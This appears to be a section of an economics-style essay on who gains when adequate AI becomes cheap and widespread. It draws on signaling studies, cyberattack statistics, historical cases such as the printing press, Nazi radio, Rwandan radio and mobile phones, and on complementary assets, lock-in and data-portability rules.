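*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers on a job site who got an AI tool for writing cover letters with workers who didn't. Those who got it wrote letters that fitted the jobs better. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who began to rely more on applicants' work histories.

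A version of the contest formula in which each side also has some other advantage shows what happened. Call the applicants' other advantages *m* and *n*, such as past jobs or a lower price:

*chance that A wins = m × a^r ÷ (m × a^r + n × b^r)*

If both applicants use adequate AI, *a* equals *b*, so they cancel out and A's chance becomes *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*). The applicant with the better work history then wins more often, even if the other would have written a much better letter without AI.

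An applicant who pays for a frontier model probably won't regain the advantage for long, because employers have also changed how they choose. When they can no longer tell from letters who is good, they give letters less weight, and *r* falls towards zero. A brilliant letter then helps little more than an adequate one. Employers can't solve the problem by having a better model read the letters if the letters no longer contain information about who is good. With fake media, by contrast, a better generator or detector still helps its owner.

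A work history is harder to fake than a letter but isn't necessarily a better guide to ability. In the model that Galdin and Silbert fitted to the site's data from before language models, visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. When they simulated a market without written signals, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to charge more and could no longer show employers that they were worth the higher price.

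These results come from a simulation in which letters carry no information, and the real market may not have gone that far. In the simulation, employers lost almost nothing because wages fell by 5%. Newcomers with no work history may be hurt most, since a careful letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. Employers who want to find good newcomers may have to pay applicants to do a short trial task, which costs more than reading letters.

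### When adequate AI is enough against an opponent

An attacker can do well with an adequate model if there are many targets, some have weak defences and a single success is enough. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

*1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%*

A model that is twice as likely to succeed on each attempt needs half as many attempts, but if attempts cost almost nothing, the attacker has little reason to pay for it. The defender has to stop every attempt. Repeated attempts work much less well against a single target, because a careful defender learns from the first failures, so the attempts are no longer independent.

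Recent cyberattacks fit this description. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of them using cheap open models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency found the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

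This suggests that adequate AI gives attackers power mainly over organisations that have neglected their defences. If 2% of 10,000 firms have neglected theirs, an attacker who doesn't care which firm it hits has 200 easy targets. Cutting that share to 1% would halve the number, whichever model the attacker uses. A firm with ordinary protection may be safe enough without the best defensive AI, as long as attackers can find easier victims elsewhere. This doesn't help a central bank or a dissident, because an attacker may want to reach them in particular.

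Defenders with access to frontier models also have a head start. Pilz and colleagues argue that they can use these models to find weaknesses in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. If open models are four months behind, defenders have about that long to find and fix the weaknesses, though many small organisations install fixes late.

The advantage of a better model disappears when both sides are near a performance ceiling. The outcome then depends on whether the task favours attack or defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that some uses of biology may strongly favour attack, since even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Defenders may be able to run more copies of their model, but in such fields that may not be enough.

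### Two political campaigns with the same tools

If rival campaigns both use AI to talk to voters, their efforts might cancel out. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't show what happens when both sides' chatbots reach the same voter, because each participant heard from only one side. But many voters will hear from only one campaign or neither, which gives the campaign with more reach an advantage.

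Suppose there are ten million voters. Campaign A texts three million of them and campaign B one million. As in the earlier example, one recipient in 50 has a full conversation, which shifts that person's opinion by 13 points. If the shifts simply add up, A moves average opinion by 0.078 points and B moves it back by 0.026, which leaves A ahead by 0.052. B has two ways to respond:

| What B does | A's remaining lead |
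|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.052 points |
| Uses a model trained with ten times the computing | 0.049 points |
| Texts twice as many people | 0.026 points |

Reach costs money, and the contest formula gives an idea of how much the two sides would spend. Suppose winning is worth $100 million to each side's backers, *r* is 1, and A and B spend *a* and *b*. An extra dollar raises A's chance of winning by *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)², so it is worth A spending more until that increase falls to one in 100 million. If both sides reason this way, each spends $25 million and still wins half the time. If A can raise a dollar with half the effort B needs, A spends twice as much as B and wins two thirds of the time.

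AI could still help a poor campaign if its main problem was producing material. A challenger with no speechwriters or translators can now write as well as the incumbent. But a rich campaign that once needed thousands of volunteers to talk to voters one by one can now use AI to buy more of those conversations. Whether the challenger gains overall depends on whether it lacked good material more than it lacked people to send it to.

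Voters may also respond as employers did. If both campaigns send large numbers of well-written messages, people may stop reading them, and a better model won't get them to start again. Campaigns might then depend more on people voters already know, such as a neighbour who knocks on the door.

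## Who gained when earlier tools of force and persuasion became cheap?

Political rivals had to cope with cheap new tools long before AI. Johannes Gutenberg invented the printing press in Mainz around 1450, and the Catholic Church became one of its first big customers. The Church ordered prayer books, papal decrees and indulgences, which promised believers less punishment for their sins. Almost seventy years later, Martin Luther's supporters used printing presses against the Church.

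### Pamphlets and the Reformation

Luther's supporters could spread his ideas without fine books. A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, so people could hide it easily and read it aloud to neighbours who couldn't read. Single printed sheets carried pictures insulting the pope. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies. Books were expensive to transport and there was no copyright, so printers in other cities reprinted his work.

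Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant, but printers preferred large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. To separate the effect of the press from these differences, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press for reasons unrelated to their religious views. Rubin also allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the reformers Luther and Zwingli were based.

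In an earlier version of the study, Rubin (2012), the effect shrinks over time, from 52 points in 1530 to 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. Rubin suggests that politics mattered more later, and that presses had by then reached many more places. Having a press early made less difference once other places had one too.

Almost all the religious variation in Rubin's data comes from the Holy Roman Empire, which covered Germany and some of its neighbours. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, doubt that the German pattern applies elsewhere. Italy took up printing early and stayed Catholic, as did Cologne, one of the Empire's main printing centres. The method also assumes that distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, which is hard to prove.

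The Church lost power, but ordinary readers gained little of it. City councils and princes often welcomed the reformers because they strengthened the councils and princes against the Church. Cities that turned Protestant generally abolished the clergy's privileges and took or destroyed the Church's wealth. In the trading cities of northern Germany, prosperous citizens with little political power used the Reformation to challenge the people in charge. German peasants rose up between 1524 and 1526, but Luther rejected their demands and the lords crushed the revolt.

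### Whoever controlled the transmitter

In Germany around 1930, a radio licence cost 2 marks a month, about two hours' pay for a skilled worker. Even a mediocre set was good enough to follow a speech. But buying a set only let people listen, and the government decided who could speak on air.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) shows how much control of radio mattered. Until 1929 German radio avoided politics. Then the government began to broadcast political news that favoured it, and kept the Nazis almost completely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. They spoke on air 28 times in the five-week election campaign that followed, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

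The researchers used the position and power of each transmitter, along with the terrain, to estimate signal strength in 958 districts. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception:

| Election | Who had airtime | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The main parties, except the Nazis and Communists | 18.2% | 22.3% |
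| March 1933 | The Nazis and their coalition partner | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The same radio sets reduced the Nazi vote in one election and increased it in the other. The increase was modest, about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since November 1932. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, and many of the poor workers they were courting had no radio.

Once in power, the Nazis wanted everyone to have a radio, so Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, ordered the mass production of an affordable set. Cheaper sets gave his ministry a larger audience, as the share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938.

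That audience didn't always believe what it heard. Adena and colleagues looked at how many Jews the authorities deported from each town before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Better radio reception meant more deportations in towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, such as those where mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death, but fewer in towns with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history.

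Radio did more direct harm in Rwanda in 1994, when extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Extremists had set up a popular station, RTLM, which called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Rwanda also had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers with a wide range of political views, but many people in the countryside couldn't read them.

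*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to measure the station's effect. A hill can block the signal to one village and not the next, regardless of how violent either would otherwise have been. The study measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village for crimes during the genocide. Increasing coverage by one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages, raised participation by 12 to 13%. Across the country, the station accounted for about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total. Coverage by the other national station, which didn't call for genocide, had no effect.

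Most of the station's effect on the militias came through people spreading the violence to other villages. The station added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could receive it and another 16,000 in neighbouring ones. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then went out to recruit in person. These 22,000 people were more than a quarter of all those prosecuted for militia violence. The station accounts for only about 7% of the people who took part outside the militias. These figures assume that reception is a good guide to who listened, because the study had no direct measure of listening.

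### Why phones helped rebels in one place and the state in another

A mobile phone lets its owner speak as well as listen, so it might help people who oppose a government. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found signs of this in Africa. They divided the continent into squares 55 km across and looked at which ones had armed conflict in 2008. An otherwise average square without phone coverage had about a 1% chance of conflict. Coverage added about 0.5 percentage points in the simpler models, and 1 to 3 points in models that allowed more fully for differences between countries. When Pierskalla and Hollenbach allowed for fighting in neighbouring squares, the effect in the simpler models just missed statistical significance. They argue that phones help rebels coordinate attacks and check that members are doing their part.

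In Iraq, phones had the opposite effect. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, studied the growth of the network between 2004 and 2009, using records of about 2,400 phone towers and nearly 169,000 attacks on Iraqi and American-led forces. Violence fell by about 40% of its average level around new towers that brought a signal to places that had none, but not around those that only added capacity where phones already worked. This makes it less likely that violence fell only because phone companies chose areas they expected to calm down.

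The insurgents had expected phones to help them. They used phones to set off roadside bombs, and they spared the phone network while attacking water and electricity supplies. They also threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the Taliban blew up some towers and ordered companies to switch others off at night, so that villagers couldn't report them to the army.

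The Taliban seem to have judged the effect of cell phones better. *Cell Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* compares small areas of Afghanistan where the signal was just strong enough for coverage with areas where it was just too weak, and finds less insurgent violence where phones worked.

Phones help rebels to organise, but they also let civilians inform on rebels without anyone seeing them, and let the state listen in. Shapiro and Siegel (2015), in *Coordination and security*, express the state's side of this in a formula:

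*chance that the government controls an area = γ × (i + e)*

In this formula, *i* is the information that civilians share, *e* is what the government learns by other means, such as intercepting calls, and *γ* measures how well the government can turn information into control. If phones raise *i* + *e* from 0.2 to 0.6, a government with a *γ* of 0.9 raises its chance of controlling the area from 18% to 54%. One with a *γ* of 0.1 goes from 2% to 6%, while the rebels get the full benefit of better coordination. Iraq's government had the support of the American army and a telephone tip line with an advertising budget of nearly $10 million. Many African governments had nothing comparable. Shapiro and Siegel warn that their full model doesn't suit wars against very weak states, so the second calculation is only a rough illustration.

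Their model also implies that phones can reduce violence even if few people call, because rebels who know that villagers could report them have a reason to keep violence below the level that would prompt a report.

The contrast between Africa and Iraq may be smaller than it looks, because the African data come largely from news reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a village with phones, so violence can seem to rise when phone coverage arrives even if the number of attacks hasn't changed. The Iraqi data come from military records, which have less of this problem. Weidmann compared the two kinds of source to test the African finding in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), and Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied with further checks. Shapiro and Weidmann think reporting bias is unlikely to explain the whole African increase, but that the true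 effect is probably much smaller than estimated.

Phones have also helped peaceful opponents, but only during economic downturns. The economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied protests across Africa between 1998 and 2012 (*Liberation Technology*, Microeconomic Insights). Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with many storms, which gave the researchers differences in coverage that had little to do with politics. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. When the economy was doing well, phones made no difference.

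The effect was larger where the state controlled the traditional media. Most of this happened before mobile internet was common, so basic phones for calls and texts were good enough. But a government can switch a network off, as Egypt's did during the protests of early 2011, although President Mubarak still lost power within weeks.

### A rifle and a filing machine

The histories of the Kalashnikov rifle and the punched-card machine are well known, though nobody has measured their effects in the same way. The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949. The Kalashnikov is less accurate at long range than its American rival, the M16, but most infantry fights take place within about 300 metres. Its loosely fitting parts keep working when they are dirty, and a new recruit can learn to use it quickly. Common estimates put the number made at 70 to 100 million, including copies and variants.

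Governments made most of these rifles and decided who got them first. The Soviet Union shared the design with allies, whose factories turned out millions more. In the 1980s the CIA bought Chinese and Egyptian versions for Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. Governments sometimes lost control of their weapons, as when the Albanian state collapsed in 1997 and crowds took more than half a million from its depots. Many of those ended up with rebels in neighbouring Kosovo.

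The automatic rifle made it cheaper to start a guerrilla war, but also to equip an army or a secret police force. It can empty a 30-round magazine in about three seconds, so a group without a steady supply of ammunition can't fight for long. Rebels who had a foreign backer or could capture supplies therefore gained much more from it than a farmer who owned a single rifle.

Punched-card machines became common, but ordinary people never had them. Herman Hollerith built them for the American census of 1890, because clerks had needed most of a decade to process the previous one. A clerk punched holes in a card to record someone's age, birthplace and so on, and the machine counted the cards by sensing the holes. It couldn't interpret anything, but a census office only needed to count and sort.

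Punched-card machines saved the most labour for organisations with millions of similar records, such as railways, insurers and governments, while a shop with 200 customers could use a notebook. IBM, which came to dominate the business, leased its machines and for decades refused to sell them, so even large users depended on it. In the 1930s, punched cards let the new American pension system track some 26 million workers. In 1942 the Census Bureau used its cards to tell the army where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army plan their removal to camps. Few people outside the government had similar tools to use against it.

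### Products that start out worse

The business scholar Clayton Christensen gave the best-known explanation of how inferior products win. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) describes small American steel mills that melted down scrap. At first, their steel was good enough only for the bars that reinforce concrete. The big steelmakers didn't mind losing that business, which earned them little, and concentrated on better steel. But the small mills kept improving and took over one product after another. Christensen argues that products often improve faster than customers' needs grow, so a cheap product eventually becomes sufficient and customers stop paying more for the better one.

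That point is the adequacy threshold, and some of the historical cases fit. African phone networks grew mostly in places that had never had landlines, so even a poor connection was an improvement. The Kalashnikov fits less well, because it beat its rivals without ever matching their accuracy. Punched-card machines don't fit at all, because the largest and most demanding customers got them first.

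The theory has also had many critics. The historian Jill Lepore argued in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that Christensen had chosen convenient examples, and that several of the companies supposedly beaten by cheap rivals had done well. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of the theory's examples for a 2015 article, and only seven fitted all four of its main elements. Christensen also predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would fail.

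Even if Christensen is right about which companies end up selling a product, his theory doesn't explain who gains power by using it. Cheap radio sets could have replaced every expensive model on the German market without giving listeners any say over the programmes.

### What the cases have in common

In each case, a low price or a low cost per record spread the use of a tool that was only good enough. Who gained depended on control of the transmitter for radio, the supply of weapons and ammunition for rifles, and the ability to act on a tip for phones. Organisation also mattered in almost every case. Preachers carried Luther's message into the cities, and militia leaders recruited for the genocide in Rwanda.

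Outsiders seem to have done best with tools they could copy or use without permission, such as pamphlets, which any printer could reprint. The Nazis' opponents couldn't broadcast from a household radio because it could only receive.

Five tools are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a fair sample, because historians and economists study the tools that seem to have changed something. Most of the measurements also compare places that had a tool with places that didn't, so they can't show what happens once everyone has it. The shrinking effect of early presses suggests that the effect could be quite different then.

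### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI has features of both pamphlets and radio. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, as they could a pamphlet, and unlike a rifle it needs no ammunition. A hosted model is more like a radio station, because whoever runs it can change its answers for every user at once. The German stations switched to pro-Nazi programmes within days of Hitler's appointment, and listeners received them without having to do anything.

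AI also improves much faster than the older tools did. Almost seventy years passed between Gutenberg's press and Luther's protest, and a Kalashnikov from the 1950s is still a useful weapon. Open-weight AI models trail the frontier by months. Armies, churches and governments had decades to learn how to use or resist the older tools. A movement that gains an advantage from AI may lose it before it has built an organisation, and a slow institution may still be writing rules for models that are already outdated.

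The older tools also needed many willing people. Someone had to fire each rifle, and someone had to punch and sort the cards. René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service under the German occupation, secretly worked for the Resistance and, by some accounts, kept information about Jews off the punched cards. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp. Software that reads and sorts the files would leave fewer people able to withhold information in this way. It could also do the paperwork for a small opposition group that has never had clerks, but the group would still need people willing to turn up to a protest.

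## What stays scarce when everyone has adequate AI?

An opposition group with free software still needs members, and a business still needs customers. The economist David Teece argued more generally in 1986 that an invention rarely earns money by itself, because somebody has to make, sell and repair it. If rivals can easily copy it, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the things needed to use it. Teece calls these things complementary assets, and they are one kind of complementary resource.

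A typical case in Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI began selling in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI couldn't provide enough of either, but General Electric and Technicare could. These two companies also had good reputations with hospitals and could copy the scanner once it was on sale. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the failure of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

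Teece expects the profit to go to owners of specialised complementary resources that rivals can't quickly build or rent, such as a network of engineers who can service scanners. A factory that can make any brand of running shoe gives its owner little bargaining power, because there are plenty of others.

Investors seem to have reasoned similarly in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model close to the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices before and after the release. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell by 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses in shopping, messaging and cloud computing, each fell by only about 1%. Google's owner Alphabet didn't fit this pattern and fell by 6.5%. Company earnings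 and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week.

### Equal AI, unequal results

Suppose a shop's results depend on whichever of three things it has least of:

*results = the smallest of AI quality, data and reach*

| | AI quality | Data | Reach | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shop | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Small shop with poor AI | 5 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Small shop with the same AI as the large one | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
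| Small shop with AI twice as good | 100 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Cheap AI doubles the small shop's results, but the large shop still does five times as well. Better AI then doesn't help the small shop any further, because too few people know the shop exists.

In practice, one resource can partly make up for another. For example, better product descriptions may bring in a few more visitors. If results were instead the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, the large shop would do only 1.7 times as well as the small one if both used the same AI, and doubling the quality of the small shop's AI would improve its results by 26%. So the remaining gap depends on how far AI can replace whatever an organisation lacks.

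### Records that no model can guess

A model trained on the whole public web can't locate a customer's parcel, because only the shop and the courier have that information. Better models make some data less valuable, such as labelled examples for training software to sort complaints, because a written instruction can now replace them. But records about particular people and events become more valuable, because the records' owners can do more with them at lower cost.

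States have some of the most complete records, because they can require people to register a birth, a house or a company. Togo didn't have a full social register, so it had to use phone data to estimate what a country with one can look up. Private messages are even harder to get. The company that runs a messaging service can read its users' messages if it hasn't encrypted them, and a government may be able to make the company hand them over, but a newspaper or a rival firm can't do either.

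AI developers hold valuable data of their own, such as Google's index of the web and the corrections that users type into chatbots. This data may be less secure than it looks, because rivals can train their own models on a chatbot's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nobody has tested the accusation in court, and Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on such data. Distillation can copy some of a model's skill but not a shop's order history, so the shop's data is better protected than the developer's.

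### Half the uploads, few of the listeners

Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, but AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

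Poor quality doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people, 97% couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. The figure is odd, since random guesses should have been right more than 3% of the time, but it doesn't suggest that listeners can easily recognise AI music.

Comparing uploads with streams exaggerates the failure of AI music, because streams include decades of older songs, and most new songs by unknown musicians probably get few listeners too. Deezer also limits the audience for AI tracks by leaving them out of its recommendations and playlists. In July it announced in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that it would delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. Users will be able to remove AI music from their search results before the end of 2026. Someone who makes good songs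 with cheap software still depends on Deezer to show them to listeners.

Deezer's restrictions haven't stopped AI music from growing. In November 2025 it made up 34% of uploads and only about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Its share of streams has at least doubled in a year, though some of the increase may be fraud. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams on Spotify, a much larger service, without telling listeners where the music came from.

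Default settings matter because most people don't change them. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, nearly a year after the first one came out. Court documents show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Apple and Google also run the two main app stores, so most companies that want to put an AI app on people's phones need their approval.

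Office software is starting to choose the AI model for its users. In October 2026 Google launched an agent for office work that picks either its own Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for each job. The analyst Nick Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a business controls the relationship with that customer. Meta, by contrast, has a frontier model but no cloud business or sales force to sell it to companies.

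### Fitting AI into an organisation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes four stages: developers improve models, developers build products from them, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change. The last stage can take decades even when the benefits are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

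A firm that wants AI to issue refunds has to connect it to the firm's systems, decide how much it may refund without approval, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need a supplier they can sue if something goes wrong. A downloaded model doesn't come with one, so many of them pay for a service even when a free model is good enough.

Large American firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in Census Bureau surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Part of this gap arises because the survey counts a large firm as a user if any one of its departments uses AI. But price isn't keeping small firms from using AI, since a basic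 chatbot is free.

Most firms that use AI haven't replaced anyone with it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% used it to help with tasks and only 2% had cut jobs. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) argues that because frontier models are now widely available, differences in firms' results must come from how well each firm can absorb the technology. That goes too far, because firms also differ in their data and customers. But the paper draws on an older theory, which seems plausible here, that a well-prepared organisation with worse technology can outperform an unprepared one with better technology.

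### Authority, force and money

Some resources, such as a judge's authority, stay scarce because the law makes them so. Teece points out that a company can rarely keep a resource entirely to itself without a government's help, such as when a state closes its market to foreign firms. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and a better model wouldn't have changed that. Force also stays scarce, because a ruler still needs police or soldiers to make arrests, and an outsider with the same software usually has neither.

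Money still matters because adequate AI is cheap for each task but not always in bulk. Taboga quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Someone who programs 1,300 hours a year would pay about $13,000 for the American model or less than $650 for DeepSeek. For a company with 1,000 such programmers, the cost would be about $13 million or less than $650,000. Anyone who has a model's weights still has to pay for the computing to run it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as a top-end gaming card can hold.

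### How a leader stays ahead without a better model

A company whose AI was once the best can keep its customers after rivals catch up, an effect called *lock-in*. Suppose a rival offers an equally good system for $10,000 a year less, but switching would cost $40,000 in new connections, retraining and lost records. A customer that expects to use the system for three years would save only $30,000, so it stays, and the leader can go on charging more. Customers who switch AI systems may also lose their chat history, the permissions they have set up for agents, and instructions they have adjusted to one model.

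Economies of scale have a similar effect. If it costs $1 million to make an AI system work with hospital records, a market leader with 1,000 hospital customers spends $1,000 per hospital, while a newcomer with 50 spends $20,000, even if its model is just as good.

IBM's personal computer shows how such advantages work and how they can end. IBM launched it in 1981, years after the first personal computers, and Teece notes that nothing in it was technically advanced. IBM still shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984, partly because buyers trusted its name. Other companies then copied the machine, and much of the profit moved to Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the operating system and processor that the copies needed.

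So far, customers seem to be less locked in to AI models than to the systems built around them. The startup Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, reportedly saving several million dollars. On OpenRouter, where switching is easy, the closed models of the four leading American developers accounted for only 23% of traffic by July 2026, although their total use was still growing. DeLong observes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that OpenAI had far more users than its rivals in 2023 but couldn't use what it learned from them to pull further ahead.

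Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that a company should be able to replace its AI model without losing the expertise it has built into its own systems. DeLong points out that Microsoft has an interest in this view because it expects to profit from helping companies build those systems. If Nadella is right, customers could change models freely and still find it hard to leave Microsoft.

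### Could agents remove these barriers?

AI might also fit itself into organisations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their adoption. Such a system could connect itself to a firm's order system, collect whatever data the firm lacks and build it an audience online. Integration, data and audiences would then get cheaper along with AI.

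The technical work seems to be getting cheaper, since GPT-6 Astra did well at Microsoft's Java upgrade even without a written guide. The same ability should make it cheaper to leave a supplier. But programming is only part of the job. Suppose a large firm needs four months of programming to connect an AI system and eight months for approvals, legal checks and staff training. An agent that programs ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 8.4. In a five-person firm whose owner can approve everything immediately, the same agent might cut the total from four months to less than two weeks. Agents could therefore help small organisations catch up, provided they trust an agent with their systems.

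The share of all American businesses using AI rose quickly, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, nine in ten saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Most of the period they looked back on came before agents could do long tasks reliably, so the survey is weak evidence about what agents can do now.

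Agents have done less to overcome shortages of data and audiences. They can collect almost any public data, but to read a company's customer records they have to get permission or break in. Judging by the Deezer figures, people who release AI music find it easier to fake an audience than to attract a real one.

Narayanan and Kapoor may have underestimated what models can do. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI later beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments that didn't test exactly that, but the results make the prediction look doubtful. Still, the AI could persuade only people who had agreed to talk to it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument that many limits on AI's influence lie outside the model. That argument would be much weaker if small firms rapidly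 caught up with large ones in the Census figures, or if new companies run mostly by agents began to win large, genuine audiences.

### Rules that could change who benefits

Governments can make some of these resources less scarce. *Data portability* rules let people take their data to another supplier, and *interoperability* rules require competing services to work together. Phone numbers provide some of the best evidence that portability can help. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they switched phone companies, and the economist Brian Viard found that prices fell as a result.

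Personal data is harder to move in a useful form. Since 2018 EU law has given people a right to take their data with them, but few seem to use it. The right covers data that people have provided, not what a company has inferred about them, and a file of old chats is little use unless another service can read it. Britain's open banking rules go further by making the largest banks share account data through a standard connection when a customer agrees. Millions of people now use open banking, though most still keep their main account with a large bank.

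Interoperability rules for messaging are too new to judge. EU law requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other apps that ask for it, and the first small apps connected in late 2025. A similar rule for AI could let people give any agent they choose access to their email, calendar and shopping accounts. It would also give thieves and careless developers more ways to reach private messages.

Making people choose between products may do little to change which one they use. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues required American users of Google to pick a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only about one percentage point of market share. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. This suggests that a newcomer with an equally good chatbot would gain more from getting people to try it than from appearing on a list of options.

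A rule helps only if it provides what an organisation is short of. In the example of the two shops, giving the small shop all the large shop's customer data would not improve its results, because its reach would still be 10. A rule that made an online marketplace show the small shop's products to twice as many people would double the shop's results.
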